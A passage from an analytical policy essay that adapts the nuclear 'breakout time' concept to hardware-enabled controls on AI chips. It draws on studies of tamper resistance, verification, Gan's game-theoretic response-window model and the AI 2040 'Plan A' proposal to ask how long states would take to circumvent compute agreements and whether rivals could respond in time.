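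Some of the technology that shared control would need is already on the market. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip widely used in data centres, checks that its built-in software carries the maker's signature, and it lets an outsider verify how its owner has set it up. But Nvidia designed these features for customers who share a machine in the cloud, and they do not protect the chip's operation from an owner willing to tamper with it physically.

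Controls built into new hardware would take years to have an effect. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second part of the ARIA study, allows one to four years to add the controls to all leading chip designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become useless for the most advanced work. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day chipmakers start in earnest, so if they started at the end of 2026, they would finish between 2030 and 2034. If engineers could easily add the controls to existing equipment, Petrie and Aarne think it might take two to four years. They had hoped for large-scale use by 2027.

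A working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, proposes a quicker route. Its system would use off-the-shelf parts fitted to existing chips, but would need guards and inspectors to make sure the equipment was wired correctly. It is meant to show what the chips are doing, which is easier than stopping an owner from using them for something else.

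Shared control also faces a political obstacle. As Ansari points out, the IAEA cannot switch off a member's reactors from abroad. Countries that import chips may refuse hardware that lets foreign governments switch off their data centres.

### Why the controls would delay a state and might not stop it

A government that holds the chips can give its engineers as much time alone with them as they need. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) therefore treats protection against physical tampering as essential for every component. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves marks that an inspector can find, while a tamper-responsive one erases the chip's secret keys or permanently disables the chip when it detects an intrusion.

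Neither is certain to work against a state. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures available today. Ansari is less worried about such attacks, because even a capable state would find it impractical to attack thousands of chips one by one. Ansari worries more about sabotage during design or manufacture, which could affect a whole production run. The paper recommends aiming for the IAEA's standard, under which a violation should leave evidence, rather than for unbreakable chips.

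A state could also leave the controlled chips alone and use others. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips under control, bringing every new chip under control, and finding the chips that are already hidden. A government that breaks the controls on its declared chips is roughly like Iran dashing for a bomb at Natanz, while one that uses a hidden data centre is closer to a sneak-out.

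Hidden chips could be a large problem from the start. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by Epoch AI, a research group, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of these to their owners, but it had identified the buildings housing only about 15% of the total. Its survey covered only large sites and used public sources, so governments could do better. Even so, any such agreement would start with a worse inventory than the one inspectors had of Iran's uranium in 2015.

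### The two clocks compared

Circumvention time is the time that a party physically holding the chips would need to use them without the others' consent. It covers only chips that are under control, just as breakout time covers only known enrichment plants. The parts correspond roughly as follows:

| Part | Breakout time | Circumvention time |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the clock | Leaders decide to race for bomb material | Leaders decide to use the chips without consent |
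| End of the clock | One significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium | Enough chips running freely for the forbidden purpose |
| Stock | Enriched uranium | Controlled chips and the AI models already trained |
| Capacity | Enrichment work per year | Chips freed from control per month |
| Inspector | The IAEA | Inspectors, a register of chips and the chips' own signed reports |
| Work left afterwards | Building the weapon | Running the forbidden computation |

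The formula resembles the one for breakout time, but it has an extra term:

Circumvention time = time to find a way around the controls + (chips needed ÷ chips freed per month)

The extra term marks a large difference between the two cases. Iran could enrich uranium beyond 3.67% by keeping its centrifuges running, without first defeating any safeguard, so the delay came from the amount of work left to do. Outsiders could calculate that work from physics, even if they argued about the inputs. Under shared control of compute, the delay would depend mostly on how hard the safeguards were to defeat, and there is no standard formula for calculating that.

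The second term can vary enormously. Suppose a state needs 100,000 chips and has already found a way to free them. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Chips freed per month | Time to free 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 months |
| 10,000 | 10 months |
| All at once | Almost none |

The last row reflects a warning from Aarne and Petrie. If each chip needs skilled physical work, a violation would be slow and limited in scale, but they cannot rule out a software flaw that would let a state bypass the controls on a great many chips very quickly. Estimates of Iran's breakout time under the deal mostly fell between three months and a year and a half. An estimate of circumvention time might have to range from days with such a flaw to years without one, and an average would not describe either case.

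The starting point is also less clear. A state could study a few chips for years and find a weakness before its leaders decided to break out, so the first term in the formula would be zero when they did. To estimate circumvention time cautiously, an analyst would assume that the state had prepared in advance, as the IAEA does for its conversion times, and would count only the time needed to free the chips.

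### Agreements with no lock

Some forms of shared control would add no delay. In what Aarne and Petrie call a verification-based agreement, the chips can produce proof of how their owner has used them, but nothing prevents the owner from using them in forbidden ways. Circumvention time is therefore zero. The other parties get notice of a violation, but the only delay is the time the forbidden computation takes.

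Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips themselves. If one side breaks a verification-based agreement, the others can drop their own restraint immediately. With enforcement by the chips, a state that has secretly found a way around the rules can race ahead while the honest parties' chips are still locked.

They reach this view with a simple model of two rival powers. Counting the value of keeping the agreement as 1, and of losing the race or suffering a catastrophe as 0, breaking the agreement does not pay as long as

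value of winning the AI race × chance of avoiding a catastrophe × chance of winning after breaking the agreement first < 1

In their main example, winning is worth 1.5 and an unrestrained race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. A state then gains by breaking the agreement only if doing so gives it more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%. Fast detection should keep its chance close to 50%, because the other side can start racing soon after the violation.

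In this model, circumvention time matters because it affects the violator's chance of winning. A long circumvention time lowers that chance if the others notice early, but not if the violator has already finished the slow work in secret. The model does not measure time in weeks or months, so it cannot be used to estimate how much delay would be enough. Its conclusions also depend heavily on how much leaders value winning, which is at least as hard to measure as the intentions of Iran's leaders were.

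### No significant quantity

No agreed amount of compute is equivalent to the significant quantity used in breakout time. The closest is the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which sets extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations (basic arithmetic steps). Crossing that threshold triggers regulation, but nobody claims that a model becomes dangerous at that point. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold tenfold.

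The right amount would also change over time. The uranium needed for a bomb depends mainly on physics and the designer's skill, and has changed little in decades. But AI researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Koopmanschap and Barten build their analysis around the possibility that the compute needed for a violation will fall. If the number of chips needed halved, the time to free them would halve too, even though the state had done nothing.

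They think finding hidden chips would be the first part of enforcement to fail. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If a violation needed only 1,000 chips, inspectors would have to search many more buildings for much fainter signs.

Trained models make the amount even harder to set. Ansari reports that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. A finished model is therefore a kind of stored work, like enriched uranium. A model that needs only fine-tuning would contain about 99% of the work, compared with 90% for uranium enriched to nearly 20%. An agreement that limited new training but let a violator keep powerful models would have a gap like the one the Iran deal would have had without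 its stockpile limit.

Aarne and Petrie have a partial answer. More efficient methods also help whoever has the most compute, so they expect the largest developers to stay ahead and to use that lead for defence. On this view, an agreement needs to govern only the most advanced systems of the day. That may be right, but the endpoint of breakout time would then be relative. A violator would need enough compute to overtake the others, and that amount, unlike a significant quantity of uranium, depends on how fast the others are advancing.

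### When part of the stock is enough

Half the material needed for a bomb is usually not enough to make one, whereas half the chips can do half the work and can start as soon as they are free.

Suppose the forbidden computation would occupy 100,000 chips for three months, or 300,000 chip-months. A state that frees 10,000 chips a month would have them all after ten months. If it waited until then to begin, it would finish in month 13. If it could instead put each chip to work as soon as it was freed, it would finish in just under eight months, before it had freed the last 20,000. Real training runs do not divide quite so neatly across a growing number of chips, but a state could still finish before its circumvention time, as defined above, had run out.

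Smaller violations would need fewer chips still. Aarne and Petrie note that training an advanced model in breach of the rules would require many compromised chips, while a few would be enough to adapt or run a model on a small scale. Removing a protected model from the controlled system might require only one. Circumvention time would therefore differ for each thing the agreement forbade, and an estimate would be of little use without specifying the violation.

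Inspectors are also much more likely to catch a large violation than a small one. To guard against sabotage in the factory, Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining about one in every thousand finished devices. If the examination never missed a compromised device, inspectors would have a 63% chance of exposing a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but about a 10% chance of exposing a batch of 100.

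### When the host is the violator

Many controls that are ready for use depend on the host government, which requires cloud companies, for example, to identify their customers and report large training runs. These rules can restrain a company, but they are of little use if the government wants to break the agreement. Aarne and Petrie note that a government could also press companies to falsify their records.

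As a last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest cutting the power to the whole site, which requires every chip to be in a monitored building. They consider only whether this is technically possible, not questions of sovereignty. A host government that had decided to break the agreement could block the shutdown, because it would control the building and the power supply and could send the inspectors home.

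Iran was the host too, and it did shut inspectors out. But no other country needed Iran's consent to run nuclear plants. Under shared control of compute, the violator might hold one of the keys. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that has found a way around the controls on its own chips and then refuses to sign renewals for everyone else. Its chips would keep running while its rivals' shut down. Letting a majority extend the existing rules would prevent this if the other parties stayed united. But those rules would still bind them, and they could not change them without the violator's signature.

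### Nothing to measure yet

Estimates of Iran's breakout time could at least draw on years of inspectors' reports. Estimates of circumvention time have no comparable record to draw on, because nobody has put AI chips under shared control.

Petrie and Aarne come closest to an estimate. They judge that states could probably defeat today's best enclosures, but they write that the cost per device is "difficult to estimate" and give no duration. The evidence from similar equipment is thin. They found four devices on sale with the highest American security rating for hardware that protects secret keys, and none had been publicly broken, although an older IBM model had. Makers of such devices often keep their defences secret, and a state that had defeated one would have no reason to announce it.

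Tests could provide some of the missing data. Aarne and Petrie propose having independent researchers attack randomly chosen devices and paying intelligence agencies to try to compromise the production process. A successful attack would show that the controls could fail within a certain time, but an unsuccessful one would show much less, since another team might have better tools or a better idea. Governments would probably keep their best results secret, as the United States did with its breakout calculations. Each party could then have a different estimate of the circumvention time, with no shared inspection data to narrow the gap.

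### Leaving by making new chips

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state with its own chip industry could leave shared control gradually by producing chips without the controls. It would not need to defeat any safeguard. Aarne and Petrie think this gradual exit "would give others a chance to react", because the state's existing chips would stay under the agreed rules while it built new ones.

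How gradual this would be depends on how fast the state could make chips. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. At that pace, a state that stopped adding controls would have as much uncontrolled as controlled compute within ten months. But the estimate reflects a worldwide supply chain, and no single state has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips, so a state acting alone would probably take much longer. Growth matters even while everyone obeys the rules, because it adds to the chips a violator could later use. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models how this shortens the time others have to respond.

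This route would be hard to hide for now. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could secretly build a factory able to make frontier AI chips, because such plants are too large and complex. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments might even deliberately spread the supply chain across countries so that none could make the chips alone. China is trying to gain the ability to make them alone. Ansari reports that analysts disagree about its progress. Some place it generations behind in key equipment, while others see some of its chips approaching recent Western designs. If China succeeds, it could leave such an agreement much faster, no matter how long the controls on its existing chips would hold.

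## Whether delay in AI compute controls would leave time to respond

A delay helps the other parties only if they can do something useful before it runs out. Against Iran, governments had to restore sanctions together or send bombers. If a government broke an AI agreement, its rivals could also restart their own AI programmes without the Security Council's permission, so Iran's case may make the prospects for responding look worse than they would be for AI. But AI may advance much faster than centrifuges enrich uranium, so even a prompt response could come too late.

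### What others could do with the time

One of the most detailed proposals for an agreement is Plan A, from *AI 2040* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to let each other audit their data centres. They pause development at the level of top human experts in 2035, then go on to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

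Thomas Larsen, who helped write Plan A, wants to spread AI development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The blogger Scott Alexander, who also helped write the plan, gives a reason in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. He thinks even a nimble and competent government would have trouble responding if the world went from roughly normal to superintelligence in a year or two.

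These benefits assume that everyone keeps the agreement. Once someone breaks it, the important measure is the time between the violation and its payoff. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That would leave plenty of time to find it. But the estimate does not apply to a government that misused its declared data centres, because it would have far more computing power.

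Locks on the chips could also delay actors whom the threat of punishment does not deter, for as long as the locks hold. Petrie and colleagues mention terrorists who are indifferent to punishment and states powerful enough to resist it.

Even a short pause may be worth having. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, simulated two countries approaching superintelligence. The chance of a catastrophe was 80% if both raced, 27% if both first paused for a year to do safety research, and 7% if they paused for two years. For these figures, Gan assumed that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, a two-year pause lowered the risk only from 99% to 79%.

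### Why the time might go to waste

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that the time to respond could shrink to almost nothing. Plan A holds back software while computing power keeps growing, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, would happen about five times faster with ten times the compute. So an explosion that would have taken a year when Plan A began would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

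At that speed, inspectors would have to notice a violation within days or even hours. The violator might already have disabled the chips' off-switches, or be ready to defend its data centres with troops. But Davidson worries most about whether the other side would choose to act.

Plan A relies on what Davidson calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's homeland. Each country's chips would also need encrypted messages from the other to keep running. If the United States broke the agreement, China would cut off the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States would respond in kind. To prevent quick rebuilding, both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which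 Davidson thinks would by then make up most of the physical economy.

Under Plan A, the victim of a violation would have little reason to respond. The fear of retaliation that stops a government from attacking first in nuclear deterrence would here discourage it from punishing a violator. Destroying the violator's data centres might also fail to bring the two sides level, because the violator could already have copied its best models somewhere safe.

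Iran's case lends this some support, though applying it to AI is an inference. Britain, France and Germany could restore sanctions in a month, but they started the procedure six years after Iran's first breach. Restoring sanctions also harmed them far less than losing their own data centres would. But a government that believed its rival was days from superintelligence would have a much stronger reason to hurry than anyone had in 2019.

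Davidson adds that the accumulated compute could make a collapse of the agreement worse than never having had one. Speeding up an intelligence explosion does little extra harm if it was almost certain to end in disaster anyway, but the harm could be large if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion. However, a pause also allows time for safety research. A year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds in Gan's model, though the model includes nothing as fast as an explosion that lasts a day.

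### How a pause uses up the response window

In Gan's model, a follower is six months behind a leader. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from picking up the leader's methods and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to close the gap. Gan bases the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not on measurements.

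Suppose both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes. The leader is still ahead when it restarts only if

time to detect the violation + time to restart < follower's catch-up time

The exception is a pause that is due to end soon, because the leader then restarts on schedule whether or not it has noticed a violation. Gan calls the time available to act on a violation the "response window" and calculates it as the catch-up time minus the time needed to restart.

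The window shrinks even if both countries comply fully, because they stop improving their AI but keep building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute doubles the speed of research. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause therefore does its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. Catching up takes 12 months for a programme that starts on the first day, 8.61 months for one that starts after a year and 5.74 months for one that starts after two, while the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

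A fixed deadline for detection can therefore fail even when inspectors meet it. In Gan's example, an agreement requires inspectors to find any violation within a year, which is about right at the start. The follower resumes work at month 12, and the inspectors find out ten months later. They have met the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader about six weeks earlier.

Better centrifuges would similarly have shortened Iran's one-year breakout time, but the deal at least restricted research on them, whereas Gan's pause does not limit the growth of compute.

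### What monitoring is worth to each side

Being able to respond in time does not guarantee that either country will keep the agreement. Gan therefore adds a game in which each country decides whether to join, pay for monitoring and comply. The outcomes have these values for each country, before the cost of monitoring:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
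| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other cheats | 0.6 |

If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both return to a race worth 1.0. If they don't, the country that cheated gets 3.2. With a 32% chance of being caught, cheating has an expected value of 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. A detection chance of about one third is therefore enough to deter cheating.

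The amount of monitoring needed depends on how soon inspectors must uncover a violation. If they would uncover it at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance that they do so within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). This chance reaches 32% when *m* × *w* is about 0.383, so halving the time available doubles the detection rate needed.

There is also a limit to what each country will pay. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, and monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by that limit gives the shortest window at which an agreement can work, 6.89 months. The window falls below this at month 18.9:

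| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than accept what that deterrence requires. This result does not depend on inspectors becoming less competent or governments less honest.

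If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold through month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause. A follower that started cheating then would not have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. At twice the cost, the agreement could not begin, because it would need a window of almost 14 months and the follower can catch up in 12.

A 32% chance of detection is low for a government worried about catastrophe. It would deter a rival that calculates exactly as the model assumes, but a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting the rival's chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country will pay for.

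### A slower restart

The baseline assumes that the leader restarts the moment inspectors report a violation. A real government would first have to judge whether the report was right and then decide what to do. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a failed check on a chip does not reveal the cause, which might be cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray. If governments treat every fault as a violation, false alarms will soon wreck the agreement, but if they excuse every fault, a cheat can pass off violations as malfunctions.

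The next table adds a delay between the report and the restart. In the last column, the entries for delays of up to two months are Gan's calculations, and those for three and four months are interpolated between Gan's catch-up times.

| Delay before restarting | Time left to detect at month 0 | At month 12 | At month 24 | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months | 18.9 |
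| 2 months | 10 months | 6.6 months | 3.7 months | 10.9 |
| 3 months | 9 months | 5.6 months | 2.7 months | About 7 |
| 4 months | 8 months | 4.6 months | 1.7 months | About 4 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 2.6 months | None | Never |

A three-month delay shortens the agreement by almost a year, and a delay of more than about 5.1 months prevents it from starting. The illustrative sanctions case built from the Iran critics' estimates exceeds that limit, because it allowed 16 weeks to confirm a violation and 12 to decide on a response, more than six months in total. A government restarting its own programme would not have to persuade Russia or China at the Security Council, so it should be quicker. But if its intelligence agencies took months to become confident of a violation, as Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh expected over Iran, most of the time available to respond would still be gone.

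### How much the result depends on the inputs

Gan says plainly that the payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative, and that no evidence guides the values given to survival and strategic control. Month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Changing one input at a time shows how far the date can move:

| Change from the baseline | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
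| None | 18.9 |
| The path to superhuman research ability takes 36 months at full speed, not 18 | 19.1 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 60% of control after a race, not half | 2.9 |
| The leader's own cheating also becomes faster as compute grows | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

As the fourth row illustrates, a country that expects to lose a race has less to gain from the agreement if it also expects a smaller share of power afterwards, so it is more tempted to cheat. A leader that insists on keeping its advantage may therefore make the agreement harder to sustain.

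The threat to restart must also be credible. Restarting lets the leader compete for control, but it costs money and makes a catastrophe more likely. In Gan's model, a government restarts only if

chance of surviving a race × value of the control it regains > extra development cost + extra expected loss from a catastrophe

The baseline passes this test, with 1.2 on the left side and 0.8 on the right. However, it uses a 40% risk of catastrophe from a race, while the AI Futures Project's assumptions put the risk at 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather let the follower win than join a race likely to kill everyone. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat to restart development becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation then works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If unrestrained development carries only a 25% risk, the threat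 is credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little from pausing that cooperation ends almost immediately at the baseline monitoring cost.

Gan's threat to restart works only while both governments think a race is survivable, so the people most afraid of a race have the least credible threat to start one. Plan A's threat of mutual destruction also depends on what the governments believe, since Davidson notes that it works only while both remain convinced that an intelligence explosion would be unacceptably dangerous.

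The model also equates being overtaken with losing. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still finishes first. The response window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because a government could use it to disable its rival's programme.

The model needs further changes to apply to Plan A. Davidson points out that Plan A would bring China nearly level with the United States in compute and, by making research public, in methods. Gan calculates how long a secret programme would need to build a decisive lead if the countries are equal. If a lead equal to the first 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, cooperation works until month 12.4, but if a six-month lead is enough, cooperation never works.

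Compute does grow more slowly in Plan A's later years, doubling every one to three years from 2034. Gan's formula for equal countries gives 22 months of cooperation if compute doubles every year and about 60 months if it doubles every three years. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, so the plan would just pass Gan's test at the slowest growth it allows for, assuming, generously, that a decisive lead takes 12 months to build. If Davidson is right that a breakout could finish within days, Plan A could not pass the test.

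### When the others hold keys

Gan's countries are rivals with AI programmes of their own, and nothing but the agreement stops them from using their chips. Under shared control, a host government would first have to defeat the locks that require other parties' consent. Adding this step changes the condition to

time to detect + time to respond < time to defeat the locks + catch-up time

Suppose the host starts work on the locks at month 24 and takes three months to defeat them. By then compute has grown further, and the host needs only about 5.1 months to catch up. The total is 8.1 months, compared with 5.7 without locks. This exceeds the 6.89 months required for cooperation, so locks could keep an agreement going after it would otherwise have failed.

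The locks help only if the other parties notice when the host starts trying to circumvent them. If the host found a weakness years earlier, it can free its chips at once, and the locks add no time. The locks might also slow the response. If the leader needs three months to release its own chips, it is left with about 5.1 months, which is less than it would have had without locks. The other parties therefore have to be able to release their chips much faster than the host can circumvent its locks. This supports Aarne and Petrie's preference for verification over locks.

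Some keyholders might have no advanced AI programme to restart. They could refuse to renew the host's licences, but this could take months to work and would not affect chips the host had already freed. Otherwise they would depend on sanctions or force. In the earlier illustration, restored sanctions took 37 weeks, or about eight and a half months. That would be barely fast enough for a violation one year into Gan's pause and too slow for one at eighteen months. This is only an inference, like everything carried over from Iran, but it suggests that a key is much less useful to a country with no programme of its own.

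### Agreeing on the response beforehand

If a restart must begin within weeks, governments cannot wait for a violation before discussing their response. They could agree in advance on what counts as a violation, who confirms it and what each party may then do without asking the others. In Gan's model, cutting the delay from two months to none extends cooperation from month 10.9 to month 18.9.

Plan A has an agreed response, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of mutual destruction. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents yell at and threaten each other until they reach a compromise. The critique also argues that nuclear deterrence benefits from the clear signal radar gives of a missile launch, whereas evidence of a dangerous AI project might come from a panel of experts who disagree. In a reply, one of Plan A's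 authors welcomed suggestions for a better structure and said that transparency and the threat of destruction would still improve on the present situation, even if governments had to work through each dispute without a set procedure.

That reply is fair, but it does not address deliberate misuse. The same critique describes a scenario in which China triggers the mutual destruction of data centres because its economy depends less on them. It is also unclear who would host the data centres. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a reader who cannot see Canadian voters accepting Chinese data centres in Canada, especially if they are put there to be an easy target for the United States. Mowshowitz thinks this would not be especially hard to solve with enough money.

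Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without a human decision. This would prevent hesitation, but people would have no chance to catch a false alarm. It also assumes that governments would trust an AI with that power while they were pausing AI because they did not trust it.

Expiring licences are a much milder way to make a response automatic, because the other parties can respond to a violation by letting the licence lapse. Iran's programme, by contrast, kept running when governments did nothing. The objection is that a quarrel over something else could also stop renewals and shut down innocent users, which gives countries a strong reason to demand long licences or look for ways around the locks.

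A restart is easier to carry out than destruction, because it leaves the responder with its own programme. But Iklé doubted that restoring the previous balance would do much to deter cheating. In Gan's example it does deter, because a race is worth far less to the cheat than continued cooperation. A government that expected to win the race might not be deterred.

### A standard that tightens

Gan recommends a deadline that shortens as compute grows, an earlier scheduled restart, or other safeguards. In the baseline, detection and restart together would have to take less than 12 months at first, less than 8.6 months after one year and less than 5.7 months after two. Petrie and colleagues' design could accommodate a shrinking deadline, since the parties could shorten the interval between updates. The Iran deal's limits, by contrast, loosened over time.

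As the number of chips needed for a violation fell, inspectors would have to work faster, and hidden chips would be harder to find. A treaty could require detection within three months even if inspectors had no way to achieve it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focus more on keeping monitored chips under control than on finding hidden ones.

Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning dangerous research as well as limiting the size of training runs, to slow the fall in the compute needed for a violation. They think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. A ban on research is harder to verify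 than a limit on chips, but without the ban, the compute needed could keep falling.

The parties could also stop the growth of compute. In Gan's model, that would keep the catch-up time at 12 months for as long as the pause lasted. Davidson leans toward a related plan, which would halt the building of data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. He acknowledges that better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that larger models with readable reasoning may be safer than smaller ones built on cleverer methods. He still prefers to begin this way, because governments can add data centres later if the plan goes badly but would be very reluctant to destroy ones they had already built. That order seems right, though it asks countries to give up the economic growth that Plan A relies on to keep the agreement popular.

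Countries could also use Gan's result to plan a series of short pauses. A pause of just under 12 months keeps the leader ahead even if cheating goes undetected, because the pause ends before the follower can catch up. If the countries renewed it, the next pause would have to last less than about eight and a half months, and the one after that less than six and a half. Each renewal would require a thorough check for cheating since the previous renewal, because a follower that had secretly advanced would start the new pause with a smaller gap to close. Frequent renewals also give each government more opportunities to leave. Alexander worries that agreements decay, citing the Iran deal and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, which expired in 2026.

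### Monitoring that survives a crisis

All the figures above assume that inspectors keep working at the agreed rate. The experience with Iran suggests that this assumption is risky, because inspectors lost access just when governments most wanted information. In Gan's example, a year into the pause, the agreement has a response window of 8.61 months and just enough monitoring to deter cheating. If a dispute kept the inspectors out for three of those months, the chance of catching a violation would fall from 32% to 22%. Making up for the gap would take more monitoring than either country is willing to pay for.

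Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, and six include satellites. If a host government expels the inspectors, satellites can still show that a data centre is running, but not what it is computing. Devices that automatically report on the chips' activity would provide some of that information. Alexander says the technology to monitor data centres for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. The host could still cut the devices' connection, so the agreement would need a rule for missing reports as well as for reports that show a violation.

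The strictest rule would let the other parties restart as soon as reports stopped. That would prevent a host from gaining time by provoking a dispute over access, but a power cut or a failed network could set off a race. A short grace period with immediate access for inspectors would be safer, provided the parties counted it as part of their response time. In Gan's example, a two-week grace period would make little difference at the start of the pause, but a two-month one would end cooperation at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

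Cheaper monitoring would help more than any of these rules, since halving its cost adds more than a year to the agreement. Gan finds that the agreement also lasts longer if both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it. This makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, so they are willing to pay for more monitoring and have less to gain by cheating. In the example, cooperation then lasts until month 25.5, and there is still a benefit as long as verifying the research raises monitoring costs by less than about 27%. But inspectors would have to judge whether safety research was genuine, which is much harder than counting chips.
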